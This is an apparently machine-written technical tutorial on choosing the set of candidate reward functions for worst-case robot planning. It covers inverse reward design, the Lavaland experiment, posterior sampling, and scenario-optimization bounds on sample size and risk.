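# How to build the set of candidate reward functions for worst-case planning

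## Planning against a set of candidate rewards

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an automated agent can get into, and a planner searches for the course of action with the highest total. Designers find it hard to write a reward function that matches what they want in every situation, so the intended reward can remain uncertain even when there is good evidence about it. Worst-case planning is one way to act under that uncertainty. It uses a set of candidate reward functions, called the uncertainty set, any of which might be the one the designer intended. The planner scores each plan by the lowest total it would get under any candidate, then picks the plan with the highest score.

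The worst-case rule can't produce a plan without a set of candidate rewards, and it doesn't specify how to choose that set. Two engineers with the same map and the same evidence about the designer can get opposite plans because one of them included a slightly wider range of rewards.

### Decision processes, returns and features

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a probability distribution over starting states), a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action are enough to fix those chances, however the agent got there. A plan, or policy in the technical literature, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly by a weighted coin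 toss. Its return is the total reward it earns on average. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the return for an endless sequence of steps as

$$R(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

where π is the plan, r the reward function, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on the rewards it gives at successive steps, and γ a discount factor below 1 that shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. For a task with a fixed end, γ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum.

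Much of the work on reward uncertainty takes place in gridworlds, small maps made of square cells. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, uses a 12-by-12 grid in which a robot moves up, down, left or right from a start cell towards a goal. Every cell carries a list of features, numbers that describe it, such as a 1 for grass and a 0 for anything else. The reward for a cell is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight, less a fixed living cost per step that makes short routes better than long ones. With φ(s) for the features of state s and w for the weights, a linear reward is

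$$r(s; w) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

Since the weights are the same in every state, they come out of the sum and out of the average:

$$R(\pi, w) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The vector μ(π) holds the plan's feature expectations, which *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) defines as the feature counts expected when following the plan. A route over three grass cells and seven dirt cells has feature expectations (3, 7). With weights of −2 for grass and −1 for dirt, its return is −13. Once a planner has this vector, it can score the plan under a thousand candidate weightings with one dot product each, without simulating the route again.

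A designer can be wrong to assume that the reward is linear in a short list of features, but the return is always linear in the reward function itself. Grand-Clément shows that the return is the sum, over all transitions, of each transition's reward times the discounted frequency with which the plan makes it. Features only compress those frequencies into something a person can read.

Feature expectations also help to explain why an observer who sees good behaviour may still not know the reward behind it. In apprenticeship learning, a machine watches an expert and tries to do as well. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the standard guarantee that if the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the true weight vector has length at most 1, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by at most ε. This holds for any such weights, so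 the learner never has to find the true ones. In a new environment without demonstrations, however, the weights matter again, and the learner may have little idea of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise point out that two rewards that lead to identical behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour at test time. A planner bound for a new environment therefore needs a distribution that contains the true reward, not just one that produces the same behaviour in training.

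### The max-min rule

Write W for the uncertainty set, here a set of weight vectors. Worst-case planning solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{w \in W}\; w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The inner minimum is a plan's score under the candidate reward where it does worst. The outer maximum selects the plan with the highest worst-case score. People often describe the inner step as an adversary's choice of reward after seeing the plan.

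With finitely many candidate rewards, worst-case planning is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. The planner maximizes a number t, subject to t being no greater than the plan's return under each candidate. Grand-Clément gives this formulation and a small example of why the best plan may need to choose actions at random. There is one state with two actions. Under the first candidate, action one gives a reward of 1 and action two gives 0; under the second, the rewards are reversed. A planner that always takes the same action gets zero reward in the worst case. A planner that takes each action half the time averages one half per step under both candidates, the highest worst-case average any plan can achieve.

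A fact about linear rewards simplifies everything that follows. Suppose W contains w₁ and w₂, and someone proposes to add a compromise between them, λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂ with λ between 0 and 1. Under the compromise a plan returns λ(w₁·μ) + (1 − λ)(w₂·μ). That is an average of two returns the planner has already considered, and an average is never below the smaller of its parts. Adding the compromise therefore leaves the minimum where it was. The same goes for averages of three candidates or three hundred, so

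$$\min_{w \in W} w \cdot \mu(\pi) \;=\; \min_{w \in \mathrm{conv}(W)} w \cdot \mu(\pi),$$

where conv(W), the convex hull, is the set of all weighted averages of members of W. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the candidates. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) gives the general version for linear problems and warns that it does not carry over to nonlinear ones. The warning matters for a reward computed by a neural network: averages of the reward functions are harmless, but averages of the networks' internal parameters may produce quite different rewards.

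Only the outermost candidates affect the plan, so building an uncertainty set means deciding where to put its edge. An engineer who believes that a strange patch of ground is either harmless or ruinous gets the same plan as one who also allows every value in between. A candidate on the edge with a probability of one in a million affects the plan as much as one with even odds.

With linear rewards, if the hull is closed and bounded, the maximum and minimum can be swapped without changing the value, as Grand-Clément proves. The worst-case plan is then also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for a single pessimistic reward in the hull, and the shape of the set determines which one. In the coin-toss example, that reward is the half-and-half mixture, under which both actions have a value of one half.

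*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies worst-case planning to a proxy reward, the reward function the designer wrote down. Its candidate set contains every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy on the states and actions a reference policy visits. In five simulated environments, the resulting agents had better worst-case returns than agents from an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. However, a candidate set built from evidence tends to be widest where there is no evidence. Liu, Sun and Zheng note that the correlation doesn't constrain rewards where the reference policy never goes, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low.

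### Inverse reward design

Work on learning from demonstrations had already treated the choice of reward as a game. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early apprenticeship learning method that sets up a zero-sum game between the learner and its environment and outputs reward weights. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied the game to fallible designers. They used the reward a designer had written to infer which other rewards the designer might have meant.

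Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects grass and dirt, prefers the robot to stay off the grass, and writes a reward that gets this right on her test maps. Then the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered. The value her reward gives lava is accidental, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it. They propose that the robot should instead treat the reward Alice wrote, the proxy, as evidence about the true reward, interpreted in light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that a proxy is likely to the extent that it produces behaviour with high true reward in the training environment.

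The model has a robot inside a designer. The designer expects a robot with proxy weights w̃ to follow a trajectory ξ (a sequence of states and actions) in the training environment M̃ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)), so that better trajectories are more likely. Averaging the features over those trajectories gives φ̃, the feature expectations that the proxy produces in training. The designer, whose true weights are w*, then chooses a proxy with probability

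$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right).$$

The number β measures skill. At β = 0 the designer picks proxies at random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the posterior, the probability distribution over candidate rewards once the planner has taken the proxy into account:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}(v)\right) dv.$$

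Here P(w) is the prior, the distribution before any evidence. The integral runs over every proxy v the designer could have written, and φ̃(v) is the training behaviour that v would have produced. The weights Alice typed affect the posterior only through the behaviour they lead to in training, so any other proxy with the same training behaviour would give the same posterior.

The normalizing constant Z̃(w) is easy to overlook, but it causes most of the difficulty. Suppose training allows two behaviours, A and B, each produced by half the possible proxies. One candidate reward function assigns them 5 and 1, and another assigns them 105 and 101. If Alice's proxy produces A, the term exp(β w·φ̃) is vastly larger for the second candidate, though both score A four points above B. Dividing by Z̃(w) removes the difference, because the extra 100 points multiply the term by the same factor for every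 proxy. But computing Z̃(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy to find out what the robot would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways to avoid this exact computation.

One is to sample. Draw N proxies at random, plan once under each, store the resulting feature expectations φᵢ, and use the average

$$\hat{Z}(w) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i\right).$$

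Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) use this form in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. The 2017 version adds a term for the behaviour that is optimal under the candidate w itself, which helped in practice. The printed formula puts that term outside the exponential, presumably by mistake. The heavy computation happens only once, since the planner can reuse the stored behaviour for every candidate. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) do this with a million candidate rewards in *Active Inverse Reward Design*.

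The other approximation replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\left(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi\right)^{\beta}, \qquad P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \;\propto\; P(w)\left[\frac{\exp\left(w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right)}{\int \exp\left(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi}\right]^{\beta}.$$

In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour, the term in brackets is the likelihood of one expert demonstration with feature counts φ̃. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as observing β such demonstrations. So the robot can plan in the training environment with Alice's proxy and treat the resulting behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, using a larger β the more it trusts her as a designer of rewards.

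Increasing trust by raising β doesn't help with the lava, though. Every trajectory in a lava-free training environment has a lava count of zero, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero and drops out of the numerator and either version of the normalizing constant. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior, whether β is 1 or 1,000. The planner's beliefs about unfamiliar terrain then come entirely from the chosen prior.

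Sometimes a feature is present in training, but the designer never has a reason to think about it. Mindermann and colleagues imagine an assistant that buys plane tickets for a woman who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye flight. She starts with a penalty on price alone, sees the assistant pick a $6 flight with a stop, adds a penalty for stops, and is satisfied when it picks the $7 nonstop. On the next trip it buys a cheap red-eye. They propose asking her more questions, each a choice between a few reward functions. The questions are selected so that her answers also reveal how she ranks the second-best options.

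### The Lavaland experiment

A planner with a posterior over rewards still needs a rule for choosing a plan. One option is to maximize the average return over the posterior. With linear rewards, as Ratner and colleagues observe, this is equivalent to planning with the mean reward, so it ignores how uncertain the planner is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled weight vectors from the posterior, used the sample as the uncertainty set, and applied the max-min rule to it.

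*Inverse Reward Design* tested worst-case planning over a set of candidate rewards in a gridworld called Lavaland, which had four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The true reward was to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid the lava. Apart from the target, training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment compared the share of runs in which the worst-case planner touched lava with the share for a robot that took the proxy reward literally.

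Two of the four conditions were deliberately easy. In the first, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, lava included, and only the proxy's weight on lava was meaningless. The second imitated reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. The robot had two sensors whose readings matched for every cell in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Here the proxies were random.

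In the harder conditions, the robot's input had no terrain indicators. It consisted of 50 numerical features drawn from a different bell-shaped distribution for each terrain type, and no feature directly identified lava. The designer intended values of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the experimenters fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three familiar terrains. In the other, they first trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target, then assigned the values to its labels.

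Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava substantially less often than the literal robot in both the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. The result was much the same with the 50 raw features, though the robot had not been told that lava existed. Rewards that happened to penalize lava-like readings were as probable as the one Alice wrote, so planning for the worst case over the sample kept the robot away from lava. Every method did worse in the classifier version. The classifier sometimes labelled a lava cell as target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot did worse because it had to reason about terrain that the classifier had already assigned to three familiar categories.

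The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works when the world is small and the danger looks different from everything in training. It is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because the designers were simulated and the team chose the details of the planner, including whether to take the worst case step by step, in a preliminary comparison that used the feature encodings of the two easy conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that, however it is tuned, the robot will avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, along with unfamiliar bad ones.

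Proxy rewards are only one source of posteriors. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, ratings, and the moments at which a supervisor hits the stop button. Each kind of feedback gets its own likelihood, and the posterior is proportional to their product times the prior. For comparisons, the chance that a person prefers trajectory ξ₁ to ξ₂ under reward R is

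$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2)]\right)},$$

with β now a measure of how consistently the person judges. Whatever the evidence, a planner seldom has a formula for the result. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that such posteriors typically come only as samples, from algorithms that wander through the space of candidates and visit each region about as often as its probability warrants.

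### A detour and a shortcut

One small example is enough to compare the ways of building a set. A robot has to cross a yard, and each step has a reward of −1. A detour over familiar ground takes 20 steps. A shortcut takes 10 steps, but one of them crosses a patch of material that never appeared in training. Let θ be the unknown weight of that patch. The two features are steps and patches, with weights (−1, θ), and the routes compare as follows.

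| Route | Feature expectations (steps, patches) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | (20, 0) | −20 under every candidate |
| Shortcut | (10, 1) | −10 + θ |

We assume that the posterior for θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. This represents the case above in which training gives no information about the patch, so the posterior is the same as the prior.

Every candidate reward function has the same penalty of 1 per step. If a planner has only one reward function, doubling every weight doesn't change its preferred route. But with a set of candidates, the planning rule compares returns across them, so doubling all of one candidate's weights would double its returns and could change the chosen route. Fixing the step penalty puts the candidates on a common scale, so θ = −6 means that crossing the patch is as bad as taking six extra steps.

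On average over the posterior, the shortcut returns −10 and the detour −20, so a planner that maximizes expected return takes the shortcut. For a worst-case planner, only the lowest θ in the set matters, by the convex-hull fact. The routes break even at θ = −10, where both return −20. If the set runs from −8 to 8, two standard deviations either side of the mean, the shortcut's worst return is −18 and the robot takes it. Widening the set to run from −12 to 12 lowers that worst return to −22, so the robot takes the detour. Choosing between the routes by coin toss doesn't improve the worst return, since the detour returns −20 under every candidate. If the set were the normal distribution's whole support, meaning every value to which it gives any probability, there would be no lowest θ and the planner would take the detour however long it was.

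The posterior probability that θ lies below −10 is about 0.6%, and even then the loss from taking the shortcut is usually small. Averaged over the whole posterior, counting cases where the shortcut is better as zero, the loss is about 0.008 of a step. Taking the detour avoids this loss but gives up 10 steps on average, which is absurd for a patch of odd-coloured gravel. A detour around lava would be reasonable, but a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 would poorly describe what the designer believes about lava.

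The example also favours caution in a way that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about. When one action scores the same under every candidate, a worst-case planner chooses an alternative only if it scores higher under every candidate. Here the detour always scores the same, so a single candidate below −10 rules out the shortcut. The robot's route therefore depends entirely on whether the method of building the set includes such a candidate.

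## Posterior samples as the set, and why more of them make the worst case worse

The robot in the yard takes the detour if its uncertainty set contains any candidate with θ below −10. When the set is a random sample from the posterior, luck decides whether such a candidate turns up. The planner draws N weight vectors, w₁ to w_N, and scores each plan by its lowest return over the sample:

$$s_N(\pi) = \min_{i = 1, \dots, N} \; w_i \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

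Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their set this way in Lavaland. The method doesn't require a formula for the posterior or a decision about the set's shape, and the resulting linear program has only N constraints. The only number to choose is N, which determines how cautious the robot will be. If the planner used an average instead of the worst case, choosing N would be a question of computing time. The Lavaland paper gives no value for N.

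### Drawing the samples

The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, the random walk through candidate rewards mentioned earlier. From its current position w, the walk proposes a nearby vector w′ by adding a small random change. It then compares the posterior density at the two points and moves to w′ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \; \frac{P(w' \mid \text{evidence})}{P(w \mid \text{evidence})}\right).$$

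If the sampler doesn't move, it records w again. The constant that makes the posterior sum to 1 cancels in the ratio, so the sampler doesn't need to compute it. But the designer model's normalizing constant Z̃(w) differs between w and w′, so it stays in the ratio, which is why inverse reward design needs the approximations described earlier.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, used such a walk to infer rewards from an expert's behaviour. They required the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, which puts all candidates on a common scale and keeps the walk on a bounded surface. In their gridworld tests they ran 10,000 steps and dropped the first 100, which still depend on the starting point. They then kept every twentieth step, because neighbouring steps resemble each other. This left 495 weight vectors.

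A walk "mixes" well if it gets around the whole posterior quickly. The standard check is to start several walks far apart and see whether they end up with the same averages and spreads. For worst-case planning it makes sense to compare the walks' lowest returns as well, because two walks can agree on the mean and disagree badly about the tail. A related figure is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \rho_k},$$

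where ρ_k is the correlation between steps k apart. It is really a measure for averages, and only a rough guide to how well a walk has explored the extremes. If the posterior has two separate regions, one where the strange patch is harmless and one where it is ruinous, a walk with short steps may stay in the harmless region throughout and look perfectly healthy.

Samples also take a lot of computation to produce. Brown and Niekum's method solves a planning problem at every step to calculate how probable the expert's actions would be under the proposed weights. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), which infers rewards for simulated driving, also plans inside the sampling loop, and this slows inference considerably. Many planners therefore use small samples, and people might naturally assume that more computing power would make the results more accurate.

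### Why the worst case keeps falling

For an average, that assumption is right. For a minimum it is wrong, and the proof takes one line. The first N + 1 draws include the first N, and the minimum over a larger collection can't be higher, so

$$s_{N+1}(\pi) = \min\left(s_N(\pi), \; w_{N+1} \cdot \mu(\pi)\right) \le s_N(\pi).$$

This holds for every plan, so the best worst-case return over all plans can't rise either.

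If the plan's return has any probability p > 0 of falling below c under the posterior, however small, the chance that N independent draws all give returns of at least c is (1 − p)^N. This shrinks to zero as N grows, so the sampled minimum eventually drops below c. Because this is true of every such c, the minimum approaches the lowest return over the posterior's support, however improbable the reward function that produces it. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gives an example in which ignoring a one-in-a-million case changes the answer from 1,000,000 to 0.

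The likelihoods used in inverse reward design and in learning from demonstrations are exponentials, which are never zero. Evidence can make a candidate reward very improbable but can't remove it, so the posterior has the same support as the prior. With enough samples, the planner chooses the plan it would have chosen from the prior's support alone, and what the designer wrote or demonstrated no longer affects the plan.

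How quickly this happens depends on the posterior's tail. As a rule of thumb, the lowest of N draws lies near the point that has a share 1/N of the posterior below it. Solving for that point gives the growth rate in each case:

- If the support is bounded, the lowest draw approaches the edge and levels off.
- If the tail is normal with standard deviation σ, the probability of falling more than x below the mean shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2σ²). Setting this equal to 1/N gives x ≈ σ√(2 ln N), which grows without limit but very slowly.
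- If the tail follows a power law, with probability (c/x)^α of falling more than x below the mean, then x ≈ c N^{1/α}. With α = 3, a thousand times as many samples makes the lowest draw ten times as extreme.

For the yard, we can compare three posteriors for θ, the weight of the unfamiliar patch, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. They are a uniform distribution, the normal distribution used so far, and a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with α = 3. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one normal draw falls below −10, which makes the planner abandon the shortcut.

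| Samples N | Expected lowest θ, uniform | Expected lowest θ, normal | Expected lowest θ, Student's t | Chance of taking the detour, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5.7 | −6.2 | −5.8 | 6% |
| 100 | −6.8 | −10.0 | −14.5 | 46% |
| 1,000 | −6.9 | −13.0 | −32.1 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | −6.9 | −15.4 | −69.5 | almost 100% |

(The √(2 ln N) formula gives the right long-run growth but overshoots at these sizes: for N = 10,000 it predicts −17.2.)

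The last column is 1 − (1 − 0.0062)^N, since a single normal draw has a 0.62% chance of falling below −10. It reaches one half near N = 111. At N = 100, two engineers who run the same code on the same evidence with different seeds get different routes about half the time. At N = 10 nearly all runs produce the shortcut, and at N = 1,000 nearly all produce the detour.

With the uniform posterior, the robot takes the shortcut at any N because the support ends at −6.9. But nothing in training bears on the patch, so an engineer has no evidence for choosing between a uniform and a normal distribution. The choice hardly matters at small N, because the three posteriors give almost the same worst case with ten samples. With 10,000 samples, the patch's worst case is ten times as bad under the Student's t posterior as under the uniform one. Large samples therefore make the plan depend on the tails of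 the prior, which people usually choose for mathematical convenience.

### More samples are not more evidence

Drawing more samples leaves the posterior unchanged, while new evidence changes it, so the two can move the worst case in opposite directions. Suppose the designer gives three separate reports on the patch, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 4, and the reports happen to average zero. By the usual rule for combining normal distributions, the posterior's standard deviation falls from 4 to 2. For a planner that draws 1,000 samples, the expected lowest θ rises from −13.0 to −6.5, and the chance of taking the detour falls from 99.8% to about 0.03%.

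Brown and Niekum's experiments show the same effect with demonstrations. They wanted an upper limit on the robot's regret, which is how much less its plan returns than the best plan under the expert's true reward. They computed one limit from posterior samples, using a high quantile of the regret instead of its maximum because the maximum depends on extreme rewards that may not match the demonstrations. They compared it with a worst-case limit that uses the expert's feature counts but ignores how probable each reward is. Over 200 random gridworlds, the worst-case limit was never too low, but it was much looser than the quantile limits, which tightened after only a few demonstrations. In a small map where a third demonstration adds no information about the reward, the quantile limits were already below 0.0074 after two demonstrations, while the worst-case limit needed the third to get that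 low.

But evidence helps only if the planner interprets it correctly. When the simulated expert acted at random 20% of the time and the model assumed a near-perfect expert, the quantile limits were often too low because the posterior had narrowed around the wrong rewards. More samples would still have lowered the worst case, but only by reaching further into a tail with the wrong shape.

### The number of samples is a risk level

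Take a fixed plan and N + 1 independent draws from the posterior. Each draw is equally likely to be the one under which the plan does worst, so the chance that the last draw is worse than all the others is

$$\frac{1}{N + 1}.$$

If the posterior is right, the designer's true reward is like one more draw from it, so a plan's true return falls below its worst return across N samples with probability 1/(N + 1). That probability is 10% with 9 samples, 1% with 99, and 0.1% with 999. An engineer who raises N from 99 to 999 to be safe has cut the accepted risk to a tenth, probably without meaning to. In *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, Campi and Calafiore call a limit of this kind in maximization problems a "probable approximate maximum".

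The figure 1/(N + 1) is an average over all the samples the planner might have drawn. A particular sample can be unlucky and miss the tail. To allow for this, choose an acceptable risk ε and a small probability β that the sampling itself goes wrong. The plan's true risk exceeds ε only if all N draws miss the worst ε of the posterior, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to at most β gives the formula in Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*:

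$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln(1/(1 - \varepsilon))}.$$

For ε = 5% and β = 5%, that is 59 draws.

### When the planner has optimized against the sample

The argument so far assumes that we chose the plan before drawing the samples. A worst-case planner draws the samples first, then searches all plans for the one with the highest worst case on them. It selects that plan partly because the samples happened to miss reward functions on which the plan does badly, so the plan's true risk can be higher than 1/(N + 1).

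The scenario approach, a branch of optimization theory, puts a limit on how much higher. It starts from the planner's linear program, in which t again stands for the worst-case return:

$$\max_{\mu \in M,\; t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le w_i \cdot \mu \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N,$$

where M is the set of feature expectations that some plan can achieve. There is one variable for each feature, plus t, so the number of variables n is at most the number of features plus one. The number of states in the map doesn't matter. Let μ\* and t\* be the solution, and let V be its violation probability, the posterior probability of a candidate under which the plan returns less than t\*.

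Calafiore and Campi (2005) prove that V is at most n/(N + 1) on average. Their proof uses support constraints, which are samples whose removal would change the solution. A problem with n variables has at most n of them, just as three planes are enough to fix a corner in three-dimensional space. Suppose we draw N + 1 samples, set one aside at random and solve with the rest. If the plan does worse than t\* under the sample set aside, then putting that sample back changes the solution, so it must be a support constraint of the full problem. At most n of the N + 1 samples are support constraints, and each sample was equally likely to be set aside. The chance that the plan does worse than t\* under that sample, which equals the average of V, is therefore at most n/(N + 1).

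Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, sharpened this into a statement about the whole distribution of V:

$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1 - \varepsilon)^{N - i}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than n heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With n = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the result for a fixed plan. The bound is exact for problems that always have n support constraints, so no better general bound of this form exists.

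Suppose a reward has nine features, so n = 10, and the designer accepts a 5% risk. With β = 0.00001, Campi and Garatti's table gives N = 581. The plan's average risk is then at most 10/582, or 1.7%, and the chance that its risk exceeds 5% is at most one in 100,000. A simpler formula gives a larger but still sufficient number. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, states it as

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + n - 1\right),$$

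which gives 821 here. Alamo and colleagues reduce the factor 2 to about 1.59, for roughly 650. Because β appears inside a logarithm, near-certainty is cheap. That wasn't so with the bound on the average alone, which would have required about 20 million samples for the same guarantee.

The theorem holds for a posterior of any shape, and engineers still build on it. For example, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) uses it to keep a simulated Boeing 747 within its limits. But the theorem has assumptions that reward planning can easily break.

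One assumption is that the draws are independent. Steps of a random walk are not, so the engineer should count only the steps left after thinning. Another is convexity, which here means that M must contain every average of two achievable feature expectations. This holds if the planner may choose between plans by tossing a coin. It fails if the planner has to pick a single route, or if it trains a neural network and stops at whatever solution it finds. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, note that the main alternative for non-convex problems, which relies on a measure of complexity called the VC dimension, typically needs more samples. For a finite list of routes, it is easier to add up the failure probabilities over the list, as Alamo and colleagues do. The required N then grows only with the logarithm of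 the list's length. For 1,000 candidate routes, 5% risk and β = 0.00001, 360 draws are enough.

The theorem also limits only how often the return falls below t\*, not how far. With a power-law posterior, the losses in the remaining 1.7% could be enormous.

### Choosing the risk first

The obvious fix is to state ε and β, compute N from them, and then keep N fixed. Any extra computing time should go into longer walks and heavier thinning rather than a larger N, so that the N samples are closer to independent.

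This makes the level of caution deliberate, but the planner still tends to be more cautious than its stated risk requires. The yard problem has two variables, the probability of taking the shortcut and t, so for a 5% risk with β = 0.00001 the binomial formula gives N = 279. With 279 draws, the robot takes the detour in 82% of runs. A planner that instead used the posterior's 5% quantile, the value of θ with 5% of the probability below it, would use θ = −6.6, give the shortcut a worst return of −16.6, and always take it. The sample has to be large enough to make it nearly certain that the risk is below 5%, so the risk is usually far below 5%.

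The gap can be wide in practice. Campi and Calafiore solved a small linear program with five variables and random errors in its constraints. Aiming for a 1% risk, they used 6,690 samples, the number an early bound called for. They then tested the solution on about six million fresh samples, and it failed in 0.09% of them. A solution that ignored the errors failed in 96.9%. This kind of test is useful for reward planning too, because once the plan is fixed, the only real work is drawing new candidates.

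Calafiore's 2016 paper builds a method around the test. The method solves the problem with too few samples to guarantee success, tests the plan on fresh samples, and starts again with new draws if the plan fails. If each attempt has at least a 60% chance of success and the test is perfect, the expected number of attempts is at most 1.67, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below one in a billion. For the nine-feature reward, each attempt would need about 210 samples instead of 581. However, the method is meant to keep the optimization problem small. When sampling is the computationally demanding step, as it is with reward posteriors, the fresh draws for testing may offset the reduction in samples per attempt.

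Discarding samples deals with over-caution more directly. The planner draws N candidates, throws out a set number R of the worst, and plans against the rest. Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, restate the guarantee for this procedure:

$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \binom{R + n - 1}{R} \sum_{i=0}^{R + n - 1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1 - \varepsilon)^{N - i}.$$

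The planner can use any rule to choose which samples to discard, provided that the final plan falls short of t\* under every discarded sample. Discarding samples requires a larger N. With 30 variables, 5% risk and β = 0.001, a planner needs 923 samples if it discards none and 1,535 if it discards five.

Picallo and Dörfler tested the effect on a problem much like the yard, in which only the lowest draw matters. The unknown was the radius of a sphere, normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the solution had to stay inside the sphere with 95% probability. The exact answer is a radius of 1.35. The smallest of 923 draws averaged −0.21 over 10,000 repetitions, which no solution can satisfy. With 1,535 draws and five discards, the average was 0.31. Their own method, which also uses the fact that only one draw matters in this problem, used 923 draws with five discards and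 averaged 0.49. All three averages are well below 1.35, partly because of the guarantee itself. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, point out that the existing bound for discarded samples isn't tight.

The gap closes as the numbers grow. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) reports that, under mild conditions, the solution converges to the exact one for the stated risk as the planner discards more samples from a correspondingly larger draw. In the yard only the shortcut's return is uncertain, so the simpler theory for a fixed plan applies. By a formula in Alamo and colleagues' paper, 1,170 draws with the lowest 40 discarded are enough for a 5% risk with β = 5%. The lowest remaining θ is then about −7.2, and the robot takes the shortcut practically every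 time. With 1,170 draws and no discards it would almost always take the detour. If R grows in proportion to N, more samples make the worst case more precise and no longer push it towards the edge of the support. (CVaR, the average over the worst tail fraction, settles down in the same way.)

Brown and Niekum's quantile limit is a version of this for a fixed plan. They sort the sampled regrets and take the value at a position slightly above the quantile they want, to allow for sampling error. With 495 samples, a 95% quantile and 95% confidence, their formula gives the 478th smallest regret, which leaves out the 17 largest.

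Discarding removes candidates by rank, regardless of the harm they represent. If the posterior gives a 3% probability to the patch being lava, a planner with a 5% risk level may discard every lava candidate and send the robot across. The same rule is sensible for odd-coloured gravel, because the worst candidates there are mostly an artefact of the normal distribution's tail.

### Too few samples

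A small sample has the opposite fault, because it can miss a danger entirely. If a danger has a posterior probability of 3%, then 20 independent draws all miss it 54% of the time, and 100 draws all miss it 5% of the time. When that happens, the planner treats the dangerous plan as safe, and its output gives no warning.

With many features the problem gets worse, because the planner can search for combinations of features that the sample has failed to cover. Suppose k features are unfamiliar and their weights have a posterior that is symmetric around zero, so that any given combination is as likely to be bad as good. A classical result in geometry gives the chance that N such draws all rate some combination as good:

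$$2^{-(N-1)} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N-1}{i}.$$

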